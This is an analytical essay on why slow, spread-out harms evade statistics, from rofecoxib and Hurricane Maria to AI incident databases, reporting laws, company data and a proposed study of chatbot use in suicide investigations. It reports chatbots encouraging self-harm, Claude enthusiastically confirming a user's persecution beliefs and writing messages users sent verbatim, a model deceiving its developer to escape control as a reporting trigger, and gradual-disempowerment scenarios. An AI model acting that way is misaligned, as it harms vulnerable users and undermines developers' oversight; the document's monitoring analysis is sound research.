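Merck began selling rofecoxib (Vioxx) in May 1999 for arthritis and other pain. By June 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration had the results of a large trial called VIGOR, in which 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck preferred the second explanation, which would have required naproxen to prevent four out of five heart attacks.

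Rofecoxib's label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002. A trial of 2,586 patients later found 45 cardiovascular events in the rofecoxib group and 25 in the placebo group. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

Reports from doctors did little to speed up recognition of the harm. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) examined the WHO's international collection of suspected side effects. The first report of a heart attack blamed on rofecoxib arrived at the end of 2003, and the statistics crossed the usual alarm threshold only in the last quarter of 2004. Of the 2,422 reports eventually filed, 93% described heart attacks that happened before the drug was withdrawn but were not reported until later. The delay is understandable, because when a 70-year-old man with arthritis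 has a heart attack, his doctor can blame his age, his blood pressure or the arthritis, which also raises the risk.

Some doctors did link rofecoxib to heart attacks and strokes. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way for de-risking* found that these events made up a large share of the adverse event reports for the drug from 1999 onward. Physicians sent most of the early reports, and the number from lawyers grew substantially after the VIGOR results appeared.

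Medical records could have confirmed the danger sooner. Patadia and colleagues found a strong association in European health records by the third quarter of 2000, although their method did not correct for other differences between people who did and didn't take the drug. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, searched British general practice records. They found a clear association two years after launch when they compared each patient's last three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with that patient's earlier months, and three years after launch when they compared patients with other patients.

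Both teams knew which drug and disease to look for, so their task was much easier than monitoring hundreds of drugs in 2000. But VIGOR had already pointed to that pair, so the delay after June 2000 came mostly from how people interpreted the evidence and only partly from missing records.

### How many people rofecoxib harmed

*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005) used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan that links its members' prescriptions to their hospital admissions and deaths. The odds of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death were 1.59 times as high for people taking rofecoxib as for people taking celecoxib, a similar drug. At high doses the ratio was 3.58, but this is based on only ten cases. Naproxen did not protect against these events.

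Mayor (2005) reported in *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* the estimate that made the news, which was that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham and colleagues reached this estimate by applying relative risks from two Merck trials, 2 for the standard dose and 5 for the high dose, to national prescription figures. Their own Californian data showed smaller risks, with odds ratios of 1.23 for the standard dose and 3.00 for the high dose compared with people who had stopped taking this kind of painkiller. Those ratios would give roughly 30,000 to 50,000 extra cases.

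Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They multiply 80 million users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in the placebo trial. The estimate is almost certainly too high, because the trial followed patients for three years, while many ordinary users took the drug for only weeks or months.

### How large an increase has to be

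Suppose a country expects N deaths of some kind in a year and the count varies only by chance. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far the count usually strays from the average, is then √N. A harm that raises deaths by a fraction f adds f × N of them, so it stands out by:

(f × N) ÷ √N = f√N standard deviations

Analysts often treat a shift of three standard deviations as strong evidence of a real change. The United States had 48,824 suicides in 2024, according to CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*. If the standard deviation is the square root of that count, or 221, then three standard deviations are about 660 deaths, or 1.4% of the total.

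That is too optimistic, because real counts vary for reasons other than chance. A recession or a change in the supply of drugs alters the risk for many people at once. Suicides rose from 48,183 in 2021 (Kekatos 2023, *Number of suicides in the US in 2022 reaches record level*) to 49,476 in 2022 (KFF, *Suicide Deaths*), an increase of 2.7%, or almost six standard deviations by the formula above. The total then fell slightly to 49,316 in 2023 (National Institute of Mental Health).

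If the yearly number of suicides has a standard deviation of 3%, three standard deviations are 9%, or about 4,400 deaths. A new cause could kill 4,000 people a year, and the total would still look like an ordinary bad year. A larger population would not make the increase easier to detect, because this kind of variation grows in proportion to the count. An increase of 4% is only 1.3 standard deviations whether a country has 50,000 suicides a year or five million.

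A few extra cases can stand out when very few are expected. If a hospital expects one case of some condition in a year, chance will produce five or more in only about one year in 270. Four extra cases are then as surprising as thousands of extra suicides. Such clusters can still mislead, since in any given year about four in every 1,000 such hospitals would see one by chance. Lenz's interviews ruled out chance as the explanation.

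Almost a million Americans enter hospital with a heart attack each year (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007, *The Tell-Tale Heart*). Even the high estimate for rofecoxib is 17,000 to 26,000 extra cases a year, an increase of around 2%. If the annual count varied only by chance, a 2% increase in a million cases would be 20 standard deviations above the expected number, but with a normal variation of 3% it would not stand out.

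The same cases are much easier to see with exposure data, meaning records of who used something, how much and when. Of the 8,143 Kaiser patients who had a heart attack or died suddenly, 68 were taking rofecoxib, so an investigator using Lenz's method would have had to interview about 120 patients to find one user. If rofecoxib multiplied the risk by 1.59, about 43 of the 68 cases would have happened anyway and 25 were extra. Those 25 amount to 0.3 standard deviations among all 8,143 cases, too few to detect, but nearly four standard deviations when compared with the 43 cases expected among rofecoxib users. The real evidence was weaker, because the number of cases among celecoxib users was also small and uncertain, though it was still enough to show a difference.

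### What excess deaths recovered after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, and the government's initial count was 64 deaths. The later official estimate was 2,975.

Some deaths from Hurricane María stayed hidden in the statistics partly because many doctors did not know how to certify a death after a disaster, according to *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*. If a woman with diabetes died because she could not get insulin, her doctor might write "diabetes", which was true but left out the storm. Using death certificates, *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* counts 18,510 deaths from mid-September 2017 to the end of March 2018, up from 16,860 in the same months a year earlier. Deaths rose from causes including heart disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, sepsis and chronic lung disease, while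 cancer deaths fell by 126.

The simple difference, 1,650, is well below 2,975, partly because many people left the island after the storm. A smaller population should have had fewer deaths. If it had been 8% smaller throughout, for example, the expected number would have been about 15,500 and the excess about 3,000.

*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) used a household survey instead of death certificates. From interviews with 3,299 randomly chosen households, it estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with a 95% confidence interval from 793 to 8,498. The interval is wide because the households reported only 38 deaths after the storm, and most of those would have happened anyway. Subtracting the expected deaths left a small number with all the uncertainty of the total. Many news reports gave only the 4,645 figure. Even the low end of the interval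 is 12 times the official count of 64, so the survey was good evidence that the official count was wrong, but it could not show precisely how many people the hurricane had killed.

Researchers have since made the method more systematic. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* combines 16 forecasting models to estimate how many people would have died in each county and month without a storm. But a count of excess deaths includes deaths from anything unusual that happened in the period. Azofeifa, Valencia and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to the pandemic in *Estimating and Characterizing COVID-19 Deaths, Puerto Rico, March–July 2020*, and treated the result as an upper limit for deaths from the virus.

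### How a slow harm enters its own baseline

Hurricane Maria struck on a known date, so analysts could use the years before it as the baseline. A slow harm often has no clear start, so its early effects can end up in the baseline.

Heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals show how a large harm can stay hidden. Brownstein and colleagues used 1997 and 1998, before rofecoxib was sold, as their baseline. The table uses their yearly rates to compare this fixed baseline with a moving one, the average of the previous two years.

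| Year | Admissions per 10,000 people | Compared with 1997–1998 | Compared with previous two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 55.0 | +10% | +10% |
| 2000 | 58.8 | +18% | +11% |
| 2001 | 62.3 | +25% | +9% |
| 2002 | 61.9 | +24% | +2% |
| 2003 | 61.1 | +22% | −2% |
| 2004 | 52.6 | +5% | −14% |
| 2005 | 48.8 | −2% | −14% |

By 2003 the moving baseline had risen so far that a rate 22% above its old level looked slightly better than normal. When the rate fell back in 2004, the fall looked unusual, rather than the earlier rise.

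Brownstein and colleagues also used a cumulative sum, which adds up each month's deviation from the fixed baseline. Chance deviations tend to cancel, while a small but lasting increase keeps accumulating until it crosses a threshold. The first alarm came in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch. The team had set the threshold to allow about one false alarm every 50 months. That rate is tolerable for one disease, but a health agency monitoring 1,000 drug-disease combinations this way would get about 20 false alarms a month.

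A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because every later change is counted as part of the harm. While rofecoxib was on sale, heart attack admissions in Boston were 18.5% higher than before and after. Americans filled about 25 million rofecoxib prescriptions in 2001, so if each lasted a month, some two million people were taking it at any time, less than 1% of the population. Even if the drug doubled their risk, and allowing for their greater age, it could hardly have raised all heart attacks by more than a few per cent. Most of the Boston rise probably had other causes, such as changes in diagnosis or in which patients came to the two hospitals. Brownstein and colleagues checked appendicitis and two other diagnoses, which did not follow the same pattern, but that can't rule out a change specific to heart attacks.

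### What makes a harm hard to see

Five features make a harm difficult to find in statistics, and several often occur together.

- The outcome is already common. Rofecoxib's heart attacks added perhaps 2% to a very large national total.
- The effect takes a long time to appear. Thalidomide also damaged nerves, causing numbness and cramps, but the patients described in an early letter to the *British Medical Journal* had taken it for between eight months and two years, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. A trial lasting a few weeks would have missed this completely.
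- The outcome has many possible causes. Researchers have linked hip fractures to proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, but Brownstein and colleagues note that a doctor would be unlikely to report a broken hip as a side effect. Old people fall for many other reasons.
- Nearly everyone is exposed. Hurricane Maria affected the whole of Puerto Rico, so researchers had no unaffected group on the island and had to compare its people with their own past.
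- Changes in opposite directions cancel out. The US suicide rate was almost the same in 2018 (14.2 per 100,000) and 2023 (14.1), as Garnett and Zehner (2025) report in *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*. Yet over those years it rose by 29.4% among Black people aged 10 to 24 and by 29.2% among those aged 25 to 44, according to CDC (2025).

Splitting the data by group can reveal changes that cancel out in the total, as it did for midlife mortality, but only if analysts choose the right groups. Emergency visits for suspected suicide attempts fell by 7.0% between 2021 and 2025, according to the CDC. They fell by 20.8% among adolescents aged 12 to 17 but rose in every age group from 26 up. These changes may have unrelated causes, but a single product that prevented 500 deaths among teenagers and caused 500 among adults would leave the total number of deaths unchanged.

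## What is recorded about harm from AI today?

Many of the harms that people blame on AI are hard to trace to it for the same reasons that heart attacks were hard to trace to rofecoxib. Loneliness, suicidal thoughts and youth unemployment were common before chatbots, and each has many causes. Public records of harm from AI come mainly from news reports, which favour sudden and dramatic events. Laws in Europe and the United States require some companies to report incidents, but they leave out most harm that builds up slowly. The most useful figures on slow effects come from AI companies' own data and, for jobs, from employers' payroll records.

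### What diffuse harm means

Diffuse AI harm is spread across many people in amounts too small or ambiguous to register as separate incidents. Suppose a chatbot makes a million lonely people slightly less likely to phone a friend. The total harm might be large, but none of them could say when it happened, and no doctor or court would have a case to record. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this a standing condition, meaning that the harm is already happening at low severity across a large population, with no clear beginning or end.

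Some researchers think such harms could add up to a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. In the decisive version, an extremely capable system causes this in one abrupt event. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they could once have survived.

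Her thought experiment is set in 2040. Fakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has worn away trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments busy with their own crises can't organize a common response.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over society gradually, without a sudden catastrophe and without any human or AI planning it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work to function. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if AI did most of the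 work and the government relied on taxes from AI profits. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, so a loss of human influence in one area would speed up losses in the others.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that people could grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrank. An analyst who watched only national income would miss the early stages of this shift, much as readers of CDC's life-expectancy reports could miss the rise in midlife deaths.

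Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also push back, and he expects conflict, reversals and sudden breaks instead of a smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that people and firms who resist using AI will lose out to competitors who don't. That is plausible for a single company but less convincing for a large country whose voters are angry about losing their jobs.

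Their economic argument has another gap. If machines replace workers, the income from the machines still goes to their owners, who by default are people. The more likely result is a small group with great power over everyone else, which would be a serious harm but would not mean that humanity as a whole had lost control.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* rejects the idea that a technology's own logic determines its social effects. It predicts that AI's impact will be slow and gradual, which would leave many chances to intervene, but concedes that the social effects are very hard to foresee. AI companions and cases of "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened when the essay appeared.

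The best reason to worry less about gradual harms than sudden ones is that people have time to respond, but that time is useful only if someone's records show the harm growing. To the objection that the combined effect of many small disruptions is too complex to track, Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to develop detailed monitoring. Her reply explains why monitoring would be valuable but doesn't show that it would work.

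### Databases built from news reports

Two of the main public records of harm from AI are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Both collect news reports of separate events, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Together they list thousands of incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms as well as proven ones, and the OECD's monitor also counts hazards, or potential dangers. A third collection, AIAAIC, works similarly.

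An event enters such a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it to an AI system and tells a reporter, and an editor thinks it worth publishing. If a man gradually stops seeing his friends because he prefers talking to a chatbot, probably no one will notice the harm.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) drew its cases from two databases that define an incident as a single event, and one of them, AIAAIC, also requires the event to be "sudden". Harms that accumulate, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, are therefore unlikely to appear in either.

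*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found the same weakness in the records of 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from all three collections. Growing dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event to report. The sources were mostly in English, so the collections probably miss many children outside English-speaking countries. Every account came from a journalist, a party to a lawsuit, a regulator or a platform rather than from a child.

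Even when a harm reaches the databases, it is hard to count. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for entries in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users came to them for support. The model found two entries for 2024, each about a single suicide. For 2025 it found 12, which it estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

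Six of the 12 entries described individual people. Three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave dangerous answers, and three were broad reports, including a warning from the American Psychological Association and a statement by OpenAI about its users. Nearly all of the 2025 total must come from the broad reports. Neither the increase from two entries to 12 nor the increase from two cases to 110,025 is a sound estimate of how the harm changed.

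Mengesha and colleagues use the database total only as a lower bound, reasoning that the true harm can't be smaller than what is already recorded. But the total is slightly too high even for a lower bound, because it counts safety testing, which harms nobody. The lower bound therefore depends on which entries an analyst accepts.

### Why the counts have no denominator

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

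recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Press-based databases contain only the result. In this invented example, a chatbot becomes safer while its incident count rises sixfold.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| Actual harms | 100 | 150 |
| Share that reaches the press | 5% | 20% |
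| Recorded incidents | 5 | 30 |

Use has tripled, and a famous lawsuit has made reporters look harder for similar cases. If the press had instead lost interest and reported only 2% of the harms in the second year, the database would contain three incidents, fewer than in the first year, even though the number of people harmed had risen by half.

An analyst needs exposure data to separate these factors. Mengesha and colleagues point out that, for most kinds of AI harm, figures on use either do not exist or are not public. Outsiders rarely know how many people use a system, how many conversations they have with it or how many decisions it makes. Selective testing creates a similar problem for figures on drug resistance, but a hospital laboratory at least knows how many samples it has tested.

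Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, since a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. That is true in principle, but press attention to chatbots and suicide has probably not stayed the same, because several deaths became major news stories from 2024 on and led to lawsuits. The rise from two entries to 12 came when reporters had the most reason to start looking for such cases.

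### What companies must report by law

A legal duty to report could remove the dependence on journalists. The table compares the existing duties with the two press-based databases.

| Record | What triggers an entry | Who reports | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News of a harm or alleged harm | The press | Harm without a distinct event |
| OECD monitor | News of an incident or hazard | The press | Harm without a distinct event |
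| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Providers and deployers | Systems outside the high-risk category |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Providers | Reports from the businesses that use the model |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | A few frontier developers | Almost anything short of a catastrophe |
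| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Almost anything short of a catastrophe |

"High-risk" is the EU's category for AI in sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. Reports about these systems go to national authorities, and reports about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine or publish the two sets. The definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

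An amending law that took effect in July 2026 has since postponed the EU's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the delay will probably postpone most of its incident reports too. It should not affect the separate duty under Article 55.

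For slow harms, the delay in reporting could be a bigger problem than the missing reports. If recruitment software spreads through European companies in 2026 and 2027 and reporting starts only afterwards, any harm from the software will already be part of the baseline.

SB 53 sets a very high threshold for reporting harm. According to Gomez and colleagues, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. The law has no rule for adding up related cases. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 towns over a year, each would count as one death, and the developer would probably have nothing to report. Even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, counts only if it hurts someone or damages property. However, a model deceiving its own developer to escape control triggers reporting before any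 harm is confirmed.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued for a broader system of reporting adverse events, which can reveal harms that regulators had not thought to list in advance. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead list a few extreme dangers, and neither requires companies to make their reports public. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the EU, California and New York had adopted a mandatory scheme for reporting AI incidents as of May 2026.

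Gomez and colleagues tested rules of this kind by combining features of existing laws into an eight-step procedure for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, then applying it to ten cases. It worked well for a state-sponsored cyberattack, which had a clear start and an obvious culprit. It worked less well for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which at its peak was producing about 6,700 fake images of people an hour without their consent. A single image would rank as a moderate harm. The procedure captured the scale of the problem only because it had a step for grouping related cases, which SB 53 and the EU rules lack in practice.

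Neither the Grok images nor psychological harm from chatbots reached the "severe" level in any single category of the written severity scale, although the procedure escalated both. The scale had no good way to score distress or emotional dependence, so the results must have rested partly on the researchers' judgement.

Alarms meant to flag unusual events also don't work for continuous harm. If companies must report harm that crosses borders, a chatbot with users in every country always meets the condition. The reports would never stop, and officials might learn to ignore them.

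### What OpenAI and Anthropic find in their own data

AI companies hold much of the missing exposure data because their servers process every conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reports the three main figures.

| Signs in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
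|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 500,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal intent | 0.15% | 1.1 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.1 million |

The number for psychosis or mania comes from Gomez and colleagues, and the other two are scaled up from it. OpenAI counted suicidal thoughts separately from the 0.07%, but Gomez and colleagues treat that figure as including them, so the total is probably larger than their paper suggests. Some people will appear in more than one row.

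These are counts of people in difficulty, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been suicidal without it, and some may have found it helpful. To learn whether ChatGPT made these users better or worse, OpenAI would need to find out what happened to them afterwards and compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

A weekly share is also hard to turn into a yearly total. The total would be 1.1 million if the same 1.1 million people showed suicidal intent every week, and more than 50 million if they were different people each week. The published share does not show where the true total lies between these two figures.

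Rare events are easy to overcount. Suppose that 500 of every million users are suicidal and that OpenAI's software finds them all, but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15%, three times the true figure. The software could also undercount, because a person who never mentions suicide directly would be easy to miss. In a later post, OpenAI says that recognizing a risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs can be subtle and spread across many messages.

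OpenAI also reported that its GPT-5 model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers in such conversations than the older GPT-4o, as judged by outside experts or clinicians. The comparison does not show how the answers affected users. The company said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety measures. This is an improvement, but a test before a model's release does not show how many people are affected afterwards.

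Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation might weaken someone's judgement or control. In some cases Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others it wrote an entire personal message, which the user then appeared to send word for word.

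Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. The rate was much higher when people asked about relationships or lifestyle. It also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, according to Gomez and colleagues. The rise could mean that Claude had become more inclined to flatter or take over, or that more people had started asking it for personal advice.

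Perhaps the most important finding is that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. A company that judged its product by customer satisfaction, or a regulator that relied on complaints, would therefore mistake this harm for an improvement.

Like OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues measured what happened in conversations, not in people's lives. Two of the paper's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the paper is not an independent test of that theory. Anthropic still deserves credit for allowing an unflattering trend to be published.

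Outsiders can't easily check either company's figures without access to the conversations. They also can't combine the figures. Gomez and colleagues note that "disempowerment potential" and OpenAI's mental health categories only partly overlap, so a higher number at one company would not show that its product was more harmful. National statistics are little help, because a chatbot could contribute to thousands of American suicides a year without clearly changing the total.

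### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment is the best-measured case. Employers have to record whom they pay every month, whether or not anyone suspects AI of doing harm. These records began long before ChatGPT, so they provide a baseline as well as a denominator.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used anonymous records from ADP, which Fortune (2026) describes as the largest US provider of payroll software. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026). The records give each worker's age and detailed occupation. The researchers matched the occupations with measures of AI exposure, which estimate how much of the work AI could do or assist with. They then compared young people in highly exposed jobs, such as customer service, with people of the same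 age in less exposed jobs.

By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. The gap had widened steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. GPA reports that total US employment has grown by around 6% since late 2022, and that employment in the most exposed occupations has also grown.

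The 19% is a difference between two groups, so it does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job. If each group had 100 workers in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the less exposed group has since grown to 110, a 19% gap leaves the exposed group with 89. If the less exposed group has instead grown to 120, the exposed group has 97 and has barely shrunk.

A large gap can appear even when nobody is out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from exposed jobs to the others. The exposed group now has 90 people and the other has 110, so the exposed group is 18% smaller. The ten who moved are all still employed, though they may have had to settle for worse jobs.

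This may explain why Wu found in September 2026 that graduate unemployment had not spiked, despite the payroll gap. A graduate is not counted as unemployed if she takes a shop job because no software company will hire her, or if she goes back to university instead of looking for work. Wu's result is therefore evidence against a wave of joblessness, but young people could still be losing their usual route into certain careers. Measuring that loss would require data on their pay and later jobs.

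Remote work, rather than AI, might explain the gap. People in the jobs most exposed to AI mostly work at a computer, so many of them can work from home. Managers who seldom meet new staff in person may find beginners harder to train and prefer to hire people with experience. That would reduce the employment of young people in exposed jobs and leave older workers unaffected, which is the pattern Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

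The timing does not clearly favour either explanation. Remote work spread rapidly in 2020, so anyone who blames it needs to explain why the gap was still widening in 2026. But SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain from 2022 onward, and ChatGPT was available for only the last few weeks of that year. If hiring weakened before ChatGPT's release, something else must have started the decline, even if AI later made it worse.

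SIEPR's chart of the payroll data follows a fixed set of firms that used ADP for five years. This avoids false changes when a firm starts or stops using ADP, but it excludes new companies. If young programmers are increasingly joining start-ups or working for themselves, the chart will show fewer of them at established firms but not where they went.

AI probably explains part of the gap, though how much is uncertain. The gap has kept growing as the technology has spread, and it is concentrated among beginners, whose routine tasks are often the easiest to automate. A sharper test would compare AI-exposed jobs done from home with those done on site. If young workers are falling behind equally in both, remote work can't be the main cause.

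## What monitoring would reveal diffuse harm from AI?

Few diffuse harms from AI have records as good as those on young people's employment. Monitoring the others would require linking data on people's exposure to AI with records of what later happens to them. Hospitals, coroners and schools already record many of these outcomes, but AI companies hold most of the exposure data.

### Seven requirements from the earlier cases

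| Requirement | Case that teaches it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes chosen in advance | Thalidomide | Counting one specific limb defect would reveal the drug in about six months, and counting all limb defects could take more than 50 years |
| A baseline from before wide use | Heart attacks in Boston | A moving baseline made a high rate look normal by 2003 |
| Exposure data | Rofecoxib | About 25 extra cases disappeared among 8,143 but stood out among the drug's 68 users |
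| Results split by age and group | White midlife mortality | Falling death rates in other groups hid the rise |
| Records that name the cause | Opioid overdoses | Certificates without a drug name hid thousands of opioid deaths |
| Prompt publication | Opioid overdoses | A national analysis published in 2007 ended with deaths in 2004 |
| Independent analysts | Rofecoxib | Merck preferred the reading of its trial that cleared its own drug |

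Because a baseline can't be collected after the fact, the one for chatbots has to come from records that began before they were widely used. For uses that have barely begun, such as chatbots inside toys, agencies could still collect baseline data on children before the toys become common.

Recording that someone used AI is not enough to identify its role in their death. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that over half of surveyed American adults have used chatbots, so finding ChatGPT on a dead person's phone is weak evidence that it contributed to the death. A useful record would include the product, model version, hours of use and purpose.

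Independent analysts also need the underlying data. Gelman and his readers could correct the midlife finding within two weeks because the death records were public. Researchers who see only the totals that an AI company releases could not do the same.

### Three outcomes to monitor

| | Self-harm | Early-career employment | Skill and independent judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing data | Emergency visits for suspected suicide attempts, and suicide investigations | Monthly payroll records | Skills tests and records of professional performance |
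| Missing exposure data | Which chatbot, how many hours, since when | Which employers use AI, for which tasks, since when | How much of the work each person did with AI |
| Workable comparison | Self-harm patients and other patients at the same hospital | The same occupation at firms that adopted AI early and late | The same people working without AI, before and after they start using it |
| Delay before a result | Months for visits, two to three years for deaths | About two months for payrolls, over a year for some proposed employer reports | Months for a trial, about ten years for the main adult survey |

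CDC's emergency department figures on self-harm are fast and split visits by age, but they don't show who used a chatbot. A hospital could ask every young patient who arrives after a suspected suicide attempt how many hours they spent with chatbots in the past month, and ask the same of patients of the same age who arrive with a broken bone. The second group would show how much use is normal in that area and month.

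Surveys alone are a weaker substitute. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is alarming, but 47.1% reported at least one chatbot harm, and a little over 60% had used conversational chatbots. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, about three-quarters of users reported a harm, which suggests that the survey counted some fairly mild experiences. The survey also relied on adolescents' memories of their conversations, so it can't show how many were injured.

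Payroll records supply the outcome and the baseline for employment, but they don't show when each employer began using AI for a given kind of work. With that date, an analyst could compare junior programmers at a firm that adopted AI in 2024 with those at a similar firm that waited until 2026. This is a better comparison than one between programmers and care workers, because a slump in the software industry would affect both firms.

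Loss of skill has the poorest data. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving about once a decade. Its latest round took place mostly in 2022 and 2023, as chatbots were arriving, so it can serve as a baseline. The next results may not appear until the 2030s. Some professions have quicker measures. Many hospitals track how often each doctor finds a precancerous growth during a colonoscopy. A hospital that gave its doctors an AI assistant could switch it off for one week in ten to see whether their unaided detection rate was falling.

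Independent judgement is even harder to measure, because researchers have no agreed test for it. One option is to give people AI advice that contains a planted error and count how many notice. If 70 of 100 accountants catch the error in their first month with the system and 50 of the same 100 catch a similar one a year later, they have probably become less careful. Researchers would have to decide beforehand which losses count as harm. People who use calculators get worse at long division, and few are worse off for it, but failing to notice when the machine is wrong is a more serious loss.

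### Asking about chatbots in suicide investigations

Suicide investigations are a good place to work out a monitoring design in detail, because the United States already has a system that could support it. CDC's National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS) combines more than 600 data elements from death certificates, coroners' and medical examiners' reports, and police reports. State staff known as abstractors read the reports, code circumstances such as debts, arguments and mental illness, and write a short narrative of each death. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* (Forsberg, Sheats and colleagues) reports 44,917 suicides for 2022, the first year with data from every state, although California, Florida and Texas covered only some counties. The reports gave circumstances for 83.5% of these deaths.

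A study of chatbot use could work like this:

1. Investigators ask relatives which chatbots the person used, for how many hours in the last month, since when, and whether the person discussed suicide with them. Where the law and the family allow, they also check the person's phone and computer.
2. They note how they know, because a relative's guess is weaker evidence than a dated conversation.
3. Abstractors code each answer as yes, no or unknown.
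4. Interviewers ask the same questions about living people of the same age, sex and area. They put them to a relative, so that both groups' information has similar gaps.
5. Researchers with no ties to AI companies compare the two groups.

The fourth step is needed because the NVDRS has no suitable comparison group. A presentation published by the National Academies lists the system's lack of data on suicide attempts and natural deaths among its limits for research. It also warns that some items combine "no" with "unknown", and this study would be ruined if it couldn't separate the two.

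The case that NPR describes shows why. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how ill she was. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of ChatGPT conversations on Rottenberg's laptop. An investigator who interviewed the family the week she died would have learned nothing about the chatbot, and a form without an "unknown" box would have recorded that she did not use one.

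Now suppose that "heavy use" means at least an hour a day, and that the study finds it in 300 of 1,000 people who died by suicide and in 200 of 1,000 comparable living people. The odds ratio compares the odds of heavy use in the two groups:

(300 ÷ 700) ÷ (200 ÷ 800) = 0.429 ÷ 0.25 = 1.71

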